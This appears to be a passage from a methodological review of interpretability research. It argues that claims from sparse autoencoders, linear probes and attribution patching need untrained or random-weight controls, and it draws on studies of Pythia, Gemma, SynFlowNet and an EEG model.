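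As with image classifiers, the explained output should be the same in every model rather than each model's own top prediction. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave random prompts to untrained models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. In a GPT-2 model with 1.2 billion parameters, a single token was the top prediction for up to 10.2% of the prompts, and that token varied with the random seed. In a small LLaMA-2 model, no token exceeded 0.1%.

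Li and colleagues also found that these preferences persist through training strongly enough to identify which seed a trained model started from. A trained model may therefore resemble its own starting weights for reasons unrelated to its architecture. Using different seeds for the untrained controls avoids this problem.

Li and colleagues also link attention sinks, the tokens that attract much of the attention in trained models, to the way attention averages. The sink is usually the first token. If a layer gives equal weight to i unrelated vectors, the variance of their average is 1/i that of a single vector. The first token has nothing before it to average with, so its attention output has ten times the standard deviation of the hundredth token's. In vision transformers, by contrast, high-norm patch tokens appeared only after a third of training.

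Attribution patching also needs an untrained control. It estimates how the output would change if an activation from one prompt replaced the corresponding activation from another, by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient. Both the difference and the gradient can depend on position before any training. If certain positions or layers also score high in untrained models, their high scores in a trained model don't alone show that training built a circuit there.

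### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers treat these directions, called latents, as candidates for the concepts a model uses. Since there are often tens of thousands of latents, researchers usually have a second language model describe each one from passages in which the latent is active. They then test how well the description predicts where else the latent is active.

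Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores depend on training. They trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, with the trained mean and variance |
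| Fully randomised | Random, with the trained mean and variance | Random, with the trained mean and variance |
| Step 0 | As initialised | As initialised |
| Noise control | New noise each time a token occurs | Trained |

For 100 latents sampled from each sparse autoencoder, a language model judged whether the marked tokens in a passage fitted the latent's description. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower. This agrees with an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

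The noise control suggests why random transformers do so well. A random layer still turns the same token into similar vectors each time, so a latent can respond to one particular word, which makes its description easy to write and verify. The control removes this consistency by using new noise at every occurrence. The fully randomised version also scored well, so high scores don't require learned embeddings.

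The text also has sparse structure that random weights preserve. If an activation is x = Dz, where only a few entries of z are non-zero, a random matrix W turns it into Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but the same few entries of z still describe the activation. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that a random network with ReLUs can make its input look sparser. They did not determine which of these effects dominates in a full transformer.

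A different statistic, entropy, did separate the versions. It measures how widely a latent's activation is spread over different tokens. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens has ln 4 ≈ 1.39. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. It tended to be lower in the randomised models and did not rise in the same way. Entropy doesn't measure abstraction directly, since the noise control had high entropy throughout. But the difference shows that models with similar description scores can have different kinds of latent.

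The scale of the random weights mattered here as well. On several of the other measures, the step-0 models differed more from the trained models than the randomised versions did. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because their randomisation preserved the scale of the trained weights.

### Concepts that disappear without training

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, got the opposite result with a method that needs no autoencoder. They look only at whether each dimension of a model's hidden state is positive or negative. A dimension scores highly for a concept, such as animals, if its sign separates words for that concept from the rest of the vocabulary. For example, a dimension that is positive for 90% of animal words and 30% of all other words scores (1 + 0.9 − 0.3)/2 = 0.8. A concept counts as detectable if at least one dimension scores 0.75 or more.

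In four trained models, nearly all of the 175 concepts were detectable. In untrained copies of three of them, 0 were detectable in Qwen 3.5-4B, 0 in Gemma 3-4B and 11 in Mistral 7B. The researchers also searched the three untrained models for concepts they hadn't named in advance, and found only one group of words, which included "widely", "itched" and "installed" and had no common meaning. They used only one random seed, but ordinary variation between seeds is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

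This result is compatible with the similar description scores on Pythia. A latent that responds to one word can have an excellent description without grouping words by meaning. Nalagatla and colleagues' score requires many related words to share a sign, and nothing in a random model makes "cat" resemble "horse".

However, their control doesn't show which weights need training. In the trained models, between 163 and 175 concepts were detectable from the embeddings alone. If the untrained copies also had random embeddings, as a fresh initialisation implies, the control removed the similarity between related words from the first layer's input.

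A random layer would preserve part of that similarity. If two vectors meet at an angle θ, a random linear unit gives them the same sign with probability 1 − θ/π. For two words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.5, that probability is 67%, compared with 50% for unrelated words. Some concepts might therefore survive if only the layers above the embeddings were random. Running the control with both random and trained embeddings would separate what the embeddings learned from what the later layers added.

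The conclusion depended on the choice of statistic in this study too. When Nalagatla and colleagues plotted all the dimensions of the hidden state across layers, they saw an expanding diamond-shaped lattice in every trained model. Untrained models for language, images and sound also showed the lattice, although training skewed it, so this plot mostly reflects the architecture. The groups of words that share signs, however, require training.

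### Linear probes on untrained networks

A linear probe is a linear model that predicts a known property from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations encode the property in an easily readable form, but the network may not have learned to encode it.

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2026) probes SynFlowNet, a network that designs molecules by combining purchasable ingredients through known reactions. The paper fits probes for eleven properties to the network's internal vectors for 32,054 molecules. It scores probes for measured quantities by R², the share of the variation they explain. For drug-likeness, R² was 0.586 for the trained network and 0.581 for an untrained one with the same architecture. The largest gain in R² from training was 0.036, for molecular flexibility, and the untrained network scored slightly higher for size and weight.

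Two other controls had not revealed this. In the first, probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance, which shows that the real scores don't come from memorisation but leaves the source of the information unknown. The second made the task harder by testing on molecules with different core structures from those in the training set. The network's vectors then predicted drug-likeness better than standard chemical descriptors did. The network receives detailed information about the atoms and bonds, and random layers appear to preserve enough of it for a linear probe, but without the untrained control the result could easily have been mistaken for learned chemistry.

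A S and colleagues used only one untrained network, so their error bars don't include variation between initialisations. They also found latents that responded to particular chemical elements, but have not yet tested whether a sparse autoencoder finds the same ones in the untrained network. These latents could reflect only the input. The original checkpoint no longer exists, so nobody can repeat or extend the study's gradient-based maps of the trained network, and researchers can now compare an untrained control only with the old maps.

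Untrained networks don't match trained ones on every task. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) probed REVE, a network pretrained on more than 60,000 hours of brain recordings, and scored the results by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Pretrained | Random weights | Hand-designed features |
|---|---|---|---|
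| Normal, mild impairment or dementia | 0.570 | 0.667 | 0.734 |
| Seizure detection | 0.793 | 0.691 | 0.739 |

The dementia result suggests that pretraining made the relevant information harder to extract with a linear probe. For seizures, pretraining clearly helped, although the random network was already well above chance. Random features computed directly from the raw signal scored only 0.505, so REVE's architecture produces useful features even without training. The pretrained network's lead over the hand-designed features was uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 11.2 percentage points. Training can therefore improve a network's features without making them clearly better than simple alternatives.

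### Random dictionaries on a trained network

An experimenter can also leave the trained model unchanged and randomise the tool used to interpret it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which holds the latents' directions. The researchers froze one or the other at random values and trained the rest. In a "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values.

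The table gives results for Gemma. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without disturbing others. The two columns come from different types of sparse autoencoder.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
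| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that random baselines match fully trained autoencoders. This is mainly true of the soft-frozen version, which is not very random because training can still change its latents substantially. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a cosine of up to 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that value, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully frozen versions are a stricter baseline, and they did clearly worse than the trained autoencoder on both measures in the table.

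Even a frozen decoder did as well as full training on one measure. When the researchers picked the single latent that best identified a topic, language or profession, accuracy was 0.70 for both. They attribute this partly to the size of the dictionary, because with 73,728 latents to choose from, some will fit a category by chance. The largest of that many independent normal values is typically more than four standard deviations above the mean.

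They also tested the autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with some directions occurring much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder all explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. This experiment supports that conclusion more directly than the random baselines do, because it compares the latents with the known directions.

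### When a control matches the trained network

If a trained model and a random one get the same score, that score alone cannot support a claim about learning, though the claim may still be true. Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. both say that their results count against the evaluation methods, not against sparse autoencoders as such.

The drug-design result is more damaging because the probe score was the evidence that the network had learned chemistry. The network's vectors do contain information about drug-likeness, but these probes provide no evidence that training put it there, even though only the trained network can design good molecules.

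Neither kind of result shows whether a network uses a feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks claims about features by strength. The weakest claims are only that a feature is present in the activations, and a successful probe supports little more than that. The strongest claims explain how the network computes its output, and require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the network's behaviour. The editing scores of the frozen dictionaries show that such interventions need baselines too.

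A match with a random control sometimes supports a finding. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured how fine-tuning changes which latents are active together in a language model. They detected the change with a random dictionary as well as with a trained one. Their claim was about the model, so this agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on a particular dictionary.

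The relevant control for a claim about fine-tuning is the model before fine-tuning, not an untrained one. Chen and colleagues found that 1% of the active latents received 42.7% of the total connection weight in the original model. The concentration was about the same after further training with reinforcement learning, so someone who examined only the later model could have attributed it to that training.

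They also compared the change caused by fine-tuning with the differences between repeated runs. Four runs give six pairs, but the pairs are not independent. If the original model were just another run, the chance that it would differ from all four by more than any two of them differ from each other could still be as high as 1/5. With n runs the limit is 1/(n + 1), the same as for comparing single values, so seven untrained networks count as seven draws even though they form 21 pairs.
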